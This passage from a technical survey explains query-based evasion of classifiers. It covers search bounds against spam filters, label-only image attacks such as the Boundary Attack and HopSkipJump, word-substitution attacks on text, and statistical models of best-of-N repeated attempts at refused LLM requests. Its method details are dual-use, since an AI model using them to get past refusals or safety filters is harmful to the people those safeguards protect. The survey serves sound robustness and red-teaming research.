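3. If the filter accepts one, make C the new upper bound and drop every direction in which it blocked the message at C. If it blocks them all, make C the new lower bound.
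4. Stop when the upper bound is at most 1 + ε times the lower bound.

The number of rounds is

L = ⌈log₂( log₂(upper/lower) / log₂(1 + ε) )⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The search takes at most 2D × L queries. A variant that takes several steps in one direction before checking the others needs at most L + (2⌈√L⌉ + 1) × 2D. Nelson and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee success with fewer queries than the larger of D and L.

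Suppose a message has 100 features, the known accepted version has a cost of 100, and the spammer knows that the minimum cost is at least 1 and wants to come within 1% of it. Then log₂ 100 is about 6.64 and log₂ 1.01 is about 0.0144, so their ratio is about 463 and L is 9. The basic search needs at most 200 × 9 = 1,800 queries and the variant at most 9 + 7 × 200 = 1,409, while any method may need at least 100. If the filter is linear, the spammer can tell from the two starting messages which half of the directions to ignore, so the basic search needs at most 900 queries. Coming within 0.1% of the minimum takes only four more rounds.

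The search is much slower when only the accepted region is convex. The accepted message closest to the spammer's original may then touch the diamond along one of its sides, where a check of the corners would miss it. Nelson and colleagues instead use a method that takes a random walk through the accepted region, cuts away a part that can't contain a close enough message, and repeats. The number of queries grows roughly with D⁵, which for 100 features is ten billion before constants and logarithmic factors. This growth is polynomial, but the search would take more emails than any spammer could send.

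### One accepted message or the whole boundary

The number of queries needed to reconstruct a convex boundary can grow exponentially with the number of features. The search above avoids this by leaving most of the boundary unexplored. After its 1,800 queries, many different filters would still fit all the responses, but the message it has found is close to the best the attacker could send under any of them. A defender therefore can't assume that a filter is safe just because its boundary is too complicated to learn.

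The result depends on how the spammer measures the distance between the original spam and an altered message. Nelson and colleagues proved that if this is straight-line distance and the blocked region is convex, every method needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. With 100 features, their formula gives more than 10⁸³ queries to get within 1% of the minimum distance. The messages within a given distance now form a ball, which has no corners. Even after the spammer finds a modest number of blocked points on its surface, an accepted message could still lie in the bulges between them. A spammer who would settle for about ten times the minimum distance could still use the same 200 directions as before.

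An accurate copy of a spam filter doesn't guarantee that a spammer can find an accepted message close to the blocked one. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) proves that if a defender can efficiently learn a type of filter from examples, an attacker can efficiently learn a copy from the filter's decisions. This seems to contradict the claim that boundaries are hard to learn, but the copy only has to agree with the filter on nearly all messages drawn from the usual mix. It could be wrong about the few unusual messages close to the blocked one.

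### What a jagged boundary changes

The proof uses convexity twice. If the corners of the diamond are blocked, convexity lets the spammer conclude that the whole diamond is blocked. It also ensures that a direction blocked at one distance from the center is blocked at every shorter distance. On a jagged boundary both conclusions can be false, because a pocket of accepted messages may lie inside the diamond or closer to the center along a direction the search has dropped.

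*Classifier Evasion*, by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, discusses such filters. Even if the blocked region is in one piece, there can be many accepted messages for which every small change either gets the message blocked or moves it further from the attacker's original, blocked message. A local search will stop at one of these. If the accepted region is in several pieces, one piece could be arbitrarily close to the original message, and finding an accepted message that is nearly as close as possible "seems impossible" unless the attacker can exploit some other structure in the filter.

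But losing the guarantee does not make the filter safer. Suppose an attacker searches along a single direction, with cost bounds of 1 and 100, against a filter that accepts every message with a cost of 40 or more. The search tests 10, then about 32, then 56, and closes in on 40. If the filter also accepts a pocket of messages with costs between 5 and 6, the search still tests 10 first, never tests below it and ends near 40, although the lowest accepted cost is now 5. If the pocket lies between 9 and 11 instead, the first query lands in it and the search ends near 9.

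On a single line, jaggedness helps this attacker when it consists of extra accepted pockets, which can never make the search end at a higher cost. Extra blocked pockets can raise the final cost. For example, if the filter also blocks messages that cost between 50 and 60, the query at 56 sends the search upward and it ends near 60.

A pocket of accepted messages is also useless to an attacker who can't find it. Lowd and Meek give the example of a filter that accepts exactly two messages, where the spammer knows only the one that is less useful to them. The known message gives no clue to the other, so the spammer can only guess. With 100 features that are each present or absent, there are about 10³⁰ possible messages.

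### Filters that decide at random

A defender could try to confuse the search by making the filter's decisions partly random. Vorobeychik and Li studied a defender who trains two filters and picks one at random for each message. If the filters disagree on a share Δ of messages and the defender uses the first with probability p, even the best copy an attacker can learn will be wrong on a share

Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

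of them. With Δ = 10% and p = ½, that is 5%.

Choosing randomly between two filters gives limited protection. In the model, a message built to evade one filter also gets past the other with probability 1 − Δ, where Δ is the share of messages on which the filters disagree. If each filter is used half the time, the message gets through with probability 1 − Δ/2, or 95% when Δ is 10%. Accurate filters rarely disagree, so the defense weakens as the filters improve. If each is wrong on 2% of messages, they disagree on at most 4%, and the attack succeeds at least 98% of the time. In tests on Enron emails, the benefit of randomizing also shrank as the filters received more training data.

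Randomly using each filter half the time worked best against an attacker who targets one particular message, while against indiscriminate attacks the defender usually did best by always using the more accurate filter. The exact success rates may be inaccurate, because the model assumes that the filters disagree about specially built messages as often as about ordinary ones. They might disagree more often, which would help the defender. But randomizing doesn't stop an attacker who finds a message that both filters accept.

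Random decisions also interfere with binary search, since one misleading response can send the search into the wrong half. Nelson and colleagues therefore expected randomized filters to be harder to search, but left open whether searching them provably takes more queries.

### From emails to prompts

With language models, too, finding one accepted prompt is different from learning the refusal boundary. An attacker can find a nearby harmful prompt that the model accepts without knowing why the model refuses or how it responds to most prompts. The query bounds, however, do not apply to language models.

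The main obstacle to applying this method to refused requests is defining the cost function. A spammer can assign a penalty to each change in advance and add up the penalties. For someone rewording a refused request, the penalty is the meaning a change removes, and there is no agreed way to measure that. The penalties also can't be added word by word, since inserting "not" can reverse a whole request. The distance between embeddings is a possible substitute, but ParaGuard's loose matches suggest that a search that minimized it could end with a prompt that no longer makes the harmful request.

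The search also works only if the attacker can query any point. There is no prompt halfway between "How do I get through my neighbor's locked front door without a key?" and "How does a front-door lock work?", and no sentence clearly corresponds to a corner of the diamond, where one feature changes a great deal and the rest stay fixed. Nelson and colleagues point out that email already has this problem, because the spammer has to send real messages and can't always construct one with the desired features.

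Getting a prompt accepted is also less useful to an attacker than getting an email past a spam filter. The recipient of an accepted email sees the sales pitch the spammer wrote, but rewording a prompt to get it accepted may also change the answer. The theory fits image classifiers better because an attacker can measure the total change to the pixels, although a neural network's boundary is generally not convex.

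## Image classifiers: following the boundary from labels alone

An image classifier gives each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "tiger cat" or "bus". Pixel changes that a person would hardly notice can make it give the wrong label. An attacker who sees only the label has much the same problem as the spammer. The original image takes the place of the blocked message, and the attacker looks for the closest image that the classifier mislabels. The guarantees for convex filters don't hold here, so attackers rely on the weaker property that most of the boundary is nearly flat over short distances. Yes-or-no responses are enough to follow such a boundary.

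### The Boundary Attack

In 2017 Brendel and colleagues published the first attack of this kind that worked on large neural networks and natural photographs. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that the classifier already mislabels, however distorted, and works back toward the original. In an untargeted attack, where any wrong label will do, the starting image is random noise. In a targeted attack, where the attacker wants one particular wrong label, it is an ordinary picture with that label. The attack then repeats four steps:

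1. Take a small step in a random direction, adjusted so that the distance to the original image stays the same. This is the sideways step.
2. Query the new image. If the classifier labels it correctly, discard it and draw another direction.
3. If the label is still wrong, move slightly toward the original and query again.
4. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong. Otherwise return to the previous one.

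The attack adjusts both step lengths as it goes. If the boundary is flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of the random steps should land on the mislabeled side. A share well below half means the boundary bends noticeably within one step, so the attack shortens the step. If the share is near half or higher, it lengthens the step. It uses a similar success rate to adjust the step toward the original, and it stops when that step has shrunk to almost nothing.

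Brendel and colleagues compared the results with three attacks that use gradients. The table shows the mean squared change per pixel value, taking the median over the test images, so lower numbers are better. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains tiny photographs. The last three columns show results for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels.

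| Attack | MNIST (×10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 (×10⁻⁶) | VGG-19 (×10⁻⁷) | ResNet-50 (×10⁻⁷) | Inception-v3 (×10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 42 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| DeepFool | 4.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

The Boundary Attack came first or second in every column, even though it used only labels. In targeted attacks, the squared size of its changes was 1.1 to 1.7 times that of the Carlini–Wagner attack. But it needed far more queries. On ResNet-50 it took about 1.2 million predictions per image to converge, while DeepFool used about 7 predictions and 37 gradient calculations. An attacker who only wants a change too small to notice can stop much sooner. In one targeted example, people could clearly recognize a cat after about 10,000 queries, while the network still labeled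 the picture a Dalmatian.

Ten runs on the same image ended at two different altered images, about equally far from the original. So an attacker can cross the boundary at more than one place close to the same image, and the starting point affects which one the attacker finds.

The Boundary Attack also got past defensive distillation, which had misled earlier researchers by making networks look robust. Distillation trains a network so that its gradients vanish, which defeats attacks that use gradients, but the Boundary Attack doesn't use them. With distillation, the squared change the attack needed rose only from 3.6 to 4.2 (×10⁻³) on the MNIST network and from 5.6 to 13 (×10⁻⁶) on the CIFAR-10 network.

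Brendel and colleagues tested the attack on two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognized more than 500 brands and another that recognized more than 10,000 celebrities. The service also returned confidence scores, but the attack received only the top name. It succeeded on the selected examples, though these models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. A few images needed changes of about 10⁻⁷, but most needed 10⁻³ to 10⁻², at least a hundred times larger when measured as distance. Some altered images had slightly visible noise. Brendel and colleagues showed five examples per model, so the test shows that the attack can work on a deployed service but doesn't measure how often it works.

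### HopSkipJump: estimating the boundary's direction

Most of the Boundary Attack's queries are wasted, because it discards every step that lands on the wrong side and learns nothing from it. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used those failures as data. Each round of their attack has three parts:

1. A binary search along the line from the current mislabeled image to the original, stopping just on the mislabeled side of the boundary.
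2. A batch of random probes around that point, which together give an estimate of the direction that leads most directly into the mislabeled region.
3. A jump in that direction. The attack starts with a long jump and halves it until the resulting image is still mislabeled.

Jumping away from the boundary helps the attacker get closer to the original because of the binary search that follows. Suppose that images have two pixels, the original is at (0, 0), and the classifier mislabels every image whose second pixel is above 1. The attacker is on the boundary at (3, 1), a distance of 3.16 from the original. A jump that raises the second pixel by 2 leads to (3, 3). A binary search along the line from there to the original finds the boundary at (1, 1), a distance of 1.41. The closest boundary point is (0, 1), at a distance of 1.

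The direction estimate in the second part is a simple average. If the boundary point is x, the probes are x + δu₁, …, x + δu_B, where each u is a random direction of length 1 and δ is a small radius. Let φ be +1 if the classifier mislabels a probe and −1 if it doesn't. The estimate is

(1/B) × [φ(x + δu₁)u₁ + … + φ(x + δu_B)u_B]

The attack averages the probe directions after reversing those that lead back to the correct label. For example, if a probe to the right is mislabeled and a probe downward is labeled correctly, the average points to the upper right. Chen and colleagues also subtract the average of φ from each response, which reduces random error when most probes land on the same side of the boundary.

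A single estimate is surprisingly poor. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, derived an approximation for the cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true direction:

cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + (d − 1)/(0.64 × B))

Here d is the number of pixel values, and the factor 0.64 applies when the probes are centered exactly on the boundary and the classifier is deterministic. For the first batch of 100 probes, the cosine is about 0.14 for a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) and 0.02 for an ImageNet image (d = 150,528). The ImageNet estimate is about 89 degrees from the true direction, barely better than a random guess. The attack works because it repeats the estimate many times and makes a little progress with each jump. The batches grow with the square root of the round number, so ten rounds use about 2,250 probes and far fewer other queries.

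The next table gives the median distance from the original for a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet.

| | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, any wrong label | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump, any wrong label | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack, chosen label | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| HopSkipJump, chosen label | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

A distance of 9.75 corresponds to a typical change of about 6 in pixel values on the 0 to 255 scale, and 0.84 to a change of about half a unit. HopSkipJump got closer to the original image with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. With 20,000 queries, a targeted attack was about thirteen times as far from the original as an untargeted one. An attacker with a refused request is in some ways closer to the targeted case, because acceptance is useful only if the answer contains what the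 attacker asked for.

All these attacks have to send many queries near the boundary. Chen and colleagues suggested that a classifier could hinder them by returning "unknown" whenever its confidence is low, or by limiting queries near the boundary. Limiting queries requires the operator to notice the search.

### Query counts in 2025 and 2026

Much of the later progress came from cutting unnecessarily precise work in HopSkipJump. To compare two directions, earlier methods used binary search to find the exact distance to the boundary along each. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) instead tests both directions at the same distance. The comparison ends once only one of the two images is mislabeled, which takes four queries on average. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) makes better use of poor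 direction estimates by adding momentum, which carries part of each earlier move into the next one. It reports better query efficiency than 13 earlier attacks.

Other attacks save queries by exploiting what images look like. A targeted attack usually starts from a picture far from the original, where a detailed estimate of the local boundary is of little use. In *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2025) first blend the original into the smooth areas of the starting picture, leaving its edges mostly alone because classifiers depend on them. They switch to following the boundary only when this stops working. Their method needed an average of 251 queries to cut the distance by 60%, compared with 845 for the next-fastest method.

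In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the patterns of fine and coarse detail in the original image to choose a promising first direction before sending any queries. They then reverse whole blocks of pixel changes at once. The table shows the share of 200 ImageNet pictures for which each attack produced any wrong label on ResNet-50 while changing no pixel value by more than 5% of its range. Both newer methods build on RayS, an attack from 2020.

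| Query budget | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the largest budget, the new attack needed a median of 39 queries, compared with 102 for ADBA and 263 for RayS. Its average was 180 because a minority of pictures needed many more. On four commercial image-labeling services, including Google Cloud Vision, it needed about 10 to 20 queries.

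The HopSkipJump column probably understates that attack. Liu and colleagues found a success rate of only 21%, but Chen and colleagues reported that after 5,000 queries on an ImageNet ResNet-50, the median across images of the largest pixel change was 1.7% of the range, which would put more than half of their images well inside the 5% limit. The experiments used different images and perhaps different settings, so the comparison with RayS and ADBA is more informative. The Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries and the newer attack's 39 are also not directly comparable, because the Boundary Attack's figure is for finding the smallest change it could, while the newer attack stops as soon as its change is within a fixed limit.

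Targeted attacks remain an active problem. The threat model in *GuidedRay* (September 2026) assumes a fixed query budget and an attacker who may hold several example pictures with the desired label. For someone probing a refusal boundary, the equivalent would be a set of prompts the system already accepts.

### Is a smoother boundary easier to follow?

Flatness enters these methods at several points. The Boundary Attack adjusts its steps until the boundary looks flat at that scale. Two successors, *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019) and *GeoDA* (2020), save queries by explicitly assuming that the boundary curves little near ordinary images. For HopSkipJump, Chen and colleagues proved that the average direction estimate has a cosine with the true direction of at least

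1 − (9/8) × (L × δ × d / G)²

where δ is the probe radius and d the number of pixel values, as before. G is the size of the gradient at the boundary, and L limits how quickly the gradient can change from one point to the next. On a perfectly flat boundary with a constant gradient, L is zero and the bound is 1. If L doubles, the possible error quadruples.

An attacker can compensate for roughness by halving the probe radius, but the radius can't shrink indefinitely because the binary search never ends exactly on the boundary. If the probes are much shorter than the remaining distance to the boundary, nearly all of them land on the same side and the attacker learns almost nothing about the direction. Roughness at a finer scale than the attacker can probe therefore spoils the estimate.

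The same roughness can also bring the boundary closer. Suppose a boundary lies at an average distance of 4 from the original image but has waves that reach in to 3. A defense that flattens the waves moves the closest crossing from 3 to 4, so the attacker has to change the image more. But it also makes every direction estimate more accurate, which might shorten the search for that crossing.

The evidence for this comes mainly from adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on deliberately altered images with their correct labels. This moves the boundary away from the images and makes it flatter. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial training may be a double-edged sword*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. The DeepFool attack, which has full access to the network, needed changes about 17 times as large on the adversarially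 trained network (3.618 instead of 0.209). But it succeeded in a median of two steps instead of four, and a maximum of four instead of 15.

For label-only attacks, Rahmati and colleagues found that adversarial training increased the necessary change by a much smaller factor, especially when the attacker had few queries. They interpret this as an effect of the boundary's flatness, but we would expect a small factor from any unfinished search. An attack that has just begun is still close to its starting image, so it is about equally far from the original on the networks with and without adversarial training, and the factor is near 1 whatever the boundary's shape.

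A comparison between two attacks in the same paper is better evidence. HopSkipJump and GeoDA did about equally well on the ordinary network. On the flatter one, GeoDA, which was designed to exploit flatness and depends on it more heavily, found much smaller changes with the same number of queries. Flatness therefore gave GeoDA an advantage over HopSkipJump, but every label-only attack that Rahmati and colleagues tested still needed larger changes on the flatter network than on the ordinary one at the same query budget.

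Chen and colleagues' own tests also suggest this. They allowed each pixel of an MNIST digit to change by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50,000 queries, HopSkipJump fooled a network protected by defensive distillation on 99% of digits, but an adversarially trained one on only 11%. For most digits, the attack found no crossing within the limit on the adversarially trained network, so its flatter boundary made little difference even if it was easier to follow.

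In *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, Sun (2025) measured the boundary's curvature using labels alone. The method finds two points on the boundary and fits a circle to the boundary between them. On ImageNet, the average logarithm of the curvature was 3.2 to 3.4 for an ordinary network and 0.2 to 2.4 for three adversarially trained ones. Networks trained for randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an image, also had flatter boundaries, and with the strongest noise the average was close to zero. Among the robust networks, those with flatter boundaries generally resisted attacks better.

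These measurements can't show that curvature alone causes this vulnerability, because robust training changes the distance to the boundary as well as its shape. Sun also found the opposite relationship within a single classifier. The boundary that an untargeted attacker has to cross is flatter than the one around a particular target label, yet untargeted attacks make faster progress. Flatness may contribute to that speed, but an untargeted attacker also has many more labels to choose from.

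High curvature hinders an attack designed for a flat boundary, though a modified attack can recover much of the loss. *CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) presents one attack that works particularly well on flat boundaries and a variant for the more curved boundaries of targeted attacks. In Sun's targeted test on ImageNet, the first attack was still at an average distance of 89.1 from the original image after 1,000 queries, compared with 63.9 for the variant and 62.8 for Sun's own attack, which adjusts to the measured curvature.

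A smoother boundary can make each step of a search more productive, but the image experiments include no case where this outweighed the greater distance to the boundary. For refusals, the outcome would depend on whether the nearest accepted prompt still makes the harmful request after smoothing moves it farther away. If it does, the attacker gets an easier search and still obtains the answer, but otherwise finding the prompt quickly is useless.

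These measurements also capture how much the boundary bends, which is not quite the same as how jagged it is. An attack that follows one continuous stretch of boundary could miss an isolated accepted pocket, just as the spammer's search could. Sun discarded extremely high curvature values as unreliable, so we can learn little from the averages about the roughest places.

### Classifiers that answer at random

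Random responses can mislead a binary search on images, as they can with spam filters. On an MNIST image, HopSkipJump's search takes about 15 queries, and if each response has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%

After such an error, later probes may be too far from the boundary to be useful. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured the effect of such errors by randomly changing a share of the labels on MNIST. The table gives the median size of the change each attack found, where smaller is better for the attacker.

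| Labels changed at random | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three queries | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Noise in 5% of responses made HopSkipJump's result almost four times as large. Repeating each query three times and taking the majority answer helped, but it more than doubled the number of queries and was still not enough when 10% of responses were noisy. The Boundary Attack also broke down under slight noise.

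PopSkipJump, the redesigned attack, treats the boundary as a gradual change in probability. It assumes that the chance of a correct label follows an S-shaped curve along the line between the two images, and it starts with many possible curves. After each response, it updates how likely each curve is and chooses the next query expected to most reduce the remaining uncertainty. This process estimates both the boundary's position and the amount of noise. The attack then calculates how many probes it needs to estimate a direction as well as HopSkipJump would without noise. It stops searching along the line once further queries there would save no more than an equal number of probes.

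The extra cost follows from the formula for the direction estimate. If a response is wrong with probability ε, the number of probes needed for the same accuracy is multiplied by

1 / (1 − 2ε)²

This number is 1.2 for an error rate of 5%, 4 for 25% and 100 for 45%. As the rate approaches one half, the responses become close to random and the number grows without limit. In practice, the attack could need a million queries per image when noise is high.

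Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested three published defenses that make a classifier random. These switch off random parts of the network, add random noise to the image, or randomly crop and resize it. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, PopSkipJump found changes about as small as HopSkipJump found on the same classifiers without the randomness. They concluded that the defenses offered almost no extra robustness. This is true of the size of the change but not of the number of queries, so an operator who charges for queries or limits them could still benefit from noise. They tested only single random decisions. Taking a vote over many noisy copies of the image is a different defense, and it can come with a proof of robustness.

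The result applies only partly to language models that sometimes refuse and sometimes answer the same prompt. PopSkipJump looks for the boundary where a wrong label becomes more likely than the correct one. Randomness makes this boundary harder to follow, but it also gives an attacker who wants one harmful answer a chance of success without crossing it. If a system accepts a prompt one time in ten, it still usually refuses, but resending the prompt would often be enough.

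### Label-only attacks on text classifiers

Words can't change by tiny amounts, so an attacker can't surround a sentence with 100 equally close probes. Researchers have still built label-only attacks on sentiment classifiers, which label reviews as positive or negative, and on topic classifiers, which sort articles into categories such as sport and business.

*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) keeps the Boundary Attack's general plan of starting far from the original and working back. The attack first replaces many words with random synonyms until the classifier changes its label. It then restores the original words wherever the label stays wrong. Finally, it keeps a group of altered texts and combines and modifies them over many rounds, favoring those closest in meaning to the original. *HQA-Attack* (2023) also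 first restores as many words as possible, then looks for closer synonyms for the rest. The restoring step is much like the spammer's method of undoing one change at a time.

*LeapAttack* (2022) is closer to HopSkipJump. It represents each word as a list of numbers, so replacing a word means moving in some direction. After bringing the text close to the boundary, it tries random replacements and uses the resulting labels to estimate which direction to move in. Moving that way usually leads to a point that doesn't correspond to any word, so the attack chooses an available synonym in roughly that direction. Each choice adds an error that has no equivalent in images.

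The number of neighbors is also limited. A sentence with ten replaceable words and five synonyms for each has only 50 neighbors that differ in one word, fewer than the probes in HopSkipJump's first batch. Combining the replacements gives about 60 million versions, but many of them will read badly or mean something else. Rewriting whole sentences offers far more variety, but there is no obvious way to combine two successful rewrites into a direction.

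To preserve meaning, these attacks allow only replacement words with similar numerical representations and use another model to score how similar the new text is to the original. Neither check is reliable. "Funny" and "odd" can be synonyms, but replacing "funny" with "odd" in a film review can turn praise into criticism. If the classifier then changes its label from positive to negative, it is correct, because the review's meaning has changed. Rewording a refused prompt can likewise change the request, so the model may be right to accept the new version.

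A text classifier is most like one with a flat boundary when the effects of separate word changes roughly add up, as they do exactly in a linear spam filter. An attacker can then test changes one at a time and combine the useful ones. If the effect of each change depends heavily on the rest of the sentence, earlier responses are a poor guide to the next edit, and the attacker has to try more rewordings of the whole sentence.

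## Repeated attempts at a refused request

An attacker who can't learn from earlier responses can still keep trying. Researchers found that randomly rewording a refused request many times eventually succeeded against the leading models in 2024. A defender can rarely test a system on that scale. A safety test might make 100 attempts per request while an attacker makes 10,000, so the defender has to use the test results to estimate the attacker's chance of success. That estimate depends mostly on the requests that the system almost never answers, and a short test provides the least information about those.

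### Averaging over unequal requests

As before, N independent attempts with a chance p each produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. In a set of K requests with different chances p₁, …, p_K, the attack success rate is the average of these probabilities:

ASR(N) = [(1 − (1 − p₁)^N) + … + (1 − (1 − p_K)^N)] / K

Here an attempt is a new random rewording and one answer to it, so p includes the luck in both.

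Suppose half the requests have p = 0.05 and the other half have p = 0.0005, so the average p is 0.02525. The table compares this set with one in which every request has the average p.

| Attempts per request | Half at 0.05, half at 0.0005 | Every request at 0.02525 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 20% | 23% |
| 100 | 52% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 70% | about 100% |
| 10,000 | 99.7% | about 100% |

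Both sets have an average success rate of 2.5% on the first attempt, but reaching 95% success takes about 4,600 attempts per request in the uneven set and 117 in the even one. After 100 attempts on each request in the uneven set, more than 99% of the requests still without a success are from the harder half, and the next attempt on a remaining request has a 0.08% chance of success on average. For a given average chance of success per attempt, the success rate over several attempts is always lower when requests differ in difficulty. The clustering of flips in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o suggests that real requests differ greatly.

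A short test can also underestimate the success rate of repeated attempts. A request with p = 0.0005 fails on all 100 attempts about 95% of the time. A defender who records p = 0 for such requests and puts the measured values into the formula will predict a success rate of about 52% at 1,000 attempts, when the true rate is 70%.

### Where a power law comes from

For each separate request, the chance that all N attempts fail shrinks exponentially. The average in the 2024 data behaved differently. It followed a power law,

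−log ASR(N) ≈ a × N^(−b)

with constants a and b that depended on the model. Once the success rate is close to 1, the left side is almost equal to 1 − ASR(N), the share of requests on which every attempt has failed. Call this the surviving share. If b is 0.5, halving the surviving share takes four times as many attempts, whether the attacker has already made 100 or 10,000.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how exponential curves for separate requests can average out to a power law. After N attempts, the attacker has probably succeeded on requests whose chance of success per attempt, p, is well above 1/N, and failed on those with p well below it. The share of requests on which every attempt has failed is therefore close to the share with p below 1/N. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the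 average follows a power law in N with exponent b exactly when the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1).

The failure rate fell exponentially as attempts increased on each of 159 harmful requests from the 2024 data. This held even for Llama 3 8B, the one model whose average did not follow a power law. The attack succeeded on every request to that model within the allowed number of attempts. Because no extremely resistant requests slowed the average, the success rate rose faster than a power law would predict.

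Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give several reasons to distrust the obvious way of using a power law, which is to plot the first 100 attempts on logarithmic scales and extend the line. The points on the line come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The power law may also hold only for large numbers of attempts, in which case the line is fitted to an early part of the curve that is a poor guide to the later part.

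### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how p is distributed across requests. They assume a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with density proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

A small α means that many requests have p close to zero. For each request, the defender counts the successes in n attempts, then chooses the α and β that make the full set of counts most likely. Zero successes on a request are then treated as evidence that its p is small, rather than exactly 0, and the counts for the other requests help determine how small.

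Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the same distribution and derive a simple rule for extending a measured success rate. For large N, the Beta model gives a surviving share proportional to N^(−α), so a rate measured at n attempts leads to the prediction

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α

Suppose a test finds 80% success at 100 attempts and α = 0.4. At 1,000 attempts, the surviving share falls from 20% to about 8%, so the predicted success rate is 92%. Reaching 95% would take 100 × (0.20/0.05)^(1/0.4) = 3,200 attempts, or about 570 with α = 0.8. By this formula, a larger α means a faster rise from the same starting point, although a remark in the paper has this backwards.

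Feng and colleagues tested the rule on 159 harmful requests, using three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points when they put each request's measured rate directly into the formula. One attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth, so a defender who compares attacks by a single attempt may prepare for the wrong one.

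A defender who can make only a fixed number of attempts can improve the estimate by choosing which requests to repeat. Kazdan and colleagues recommend making more attempts on the requests that have yielded the fewest successes. For a simpler estimator, they derived the best allocation, which gives the most attempts to requests with p = 1/(2N), where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and N is the number of attempts being predicted. To predict 1,000 attempts, the defender should concentrate on requests that succeed about once in 2,000 tries. The defender can't know in advance which requests those are, but can rule out any that have already succeeded ten times.

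All these calculations still assume independent attempts, and Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who adapt to earlier responses.

### Separating rewordings from repeated answers

An attempt can fail because the rewording was poor or because the model happened to refuse a good one. The Beta model combines both into a single p. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, separates them with a model from the physics of glasses, in which a trapped particle escapes only if it gets over a barrier. In slightly different notation from the paper's, the chance that one answer to one rewording is harmful is

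p = min(1, e^(−s − h/T))

where s is the request's baseline safety, h is an extra barrier that depends on the rewording, and T is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Each rewording of a request draws its own h from an exponential distribution with rate r, so the average extra barrier is 1/r. A request with a high r is more susceptible to rewording.

For example, if a request has s = 2 at temperature 1, a rewording with h = 1 gets a harmful answer 5% of the time, and one with h = 4 gets it 0.25% of the time. Even a perfect rewording, with h = 0, succeeds only 13.5% of the time, because the baseline s is still 2.

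The attack success rate now depends on the number of rewordings, N, and the number of answers to each, M:

ASR(N, M) = average over requests of { 1 − [average over rewordings of (1 − p)^M]^N }

Rewording a refused request can work more often than resending it unchanged. Suppose half the rewordings of a request succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do. Sending one randomly chosen rewording ten times succeeds at least once about 33% of the time, while sending ten random rewordings once each does so about 40% of the time. A safety test that only resends a fixed wording will therefore underestimate how often an attacker who keeps changing the wording succeeds.

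Five numbers describe a model: the mean and spread of s across requests, the mean and spread of log r, and the correlation between s and log r. Biroli estimated them for five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

| Model | Mean of s | Spread of s | Mean of log r | Spread of log r | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, before safety training | 0.56 | 0.25 | 2.03 | 0.84 | −0.33 |
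| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 2.14 | 1.29 | −2.09 | 1.11 | −0.22 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 1.81 | 0.63 | −0.90 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.47 | 0.72 | −1.97 | 1.76 | −0.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.68 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.36 | −0.46 |

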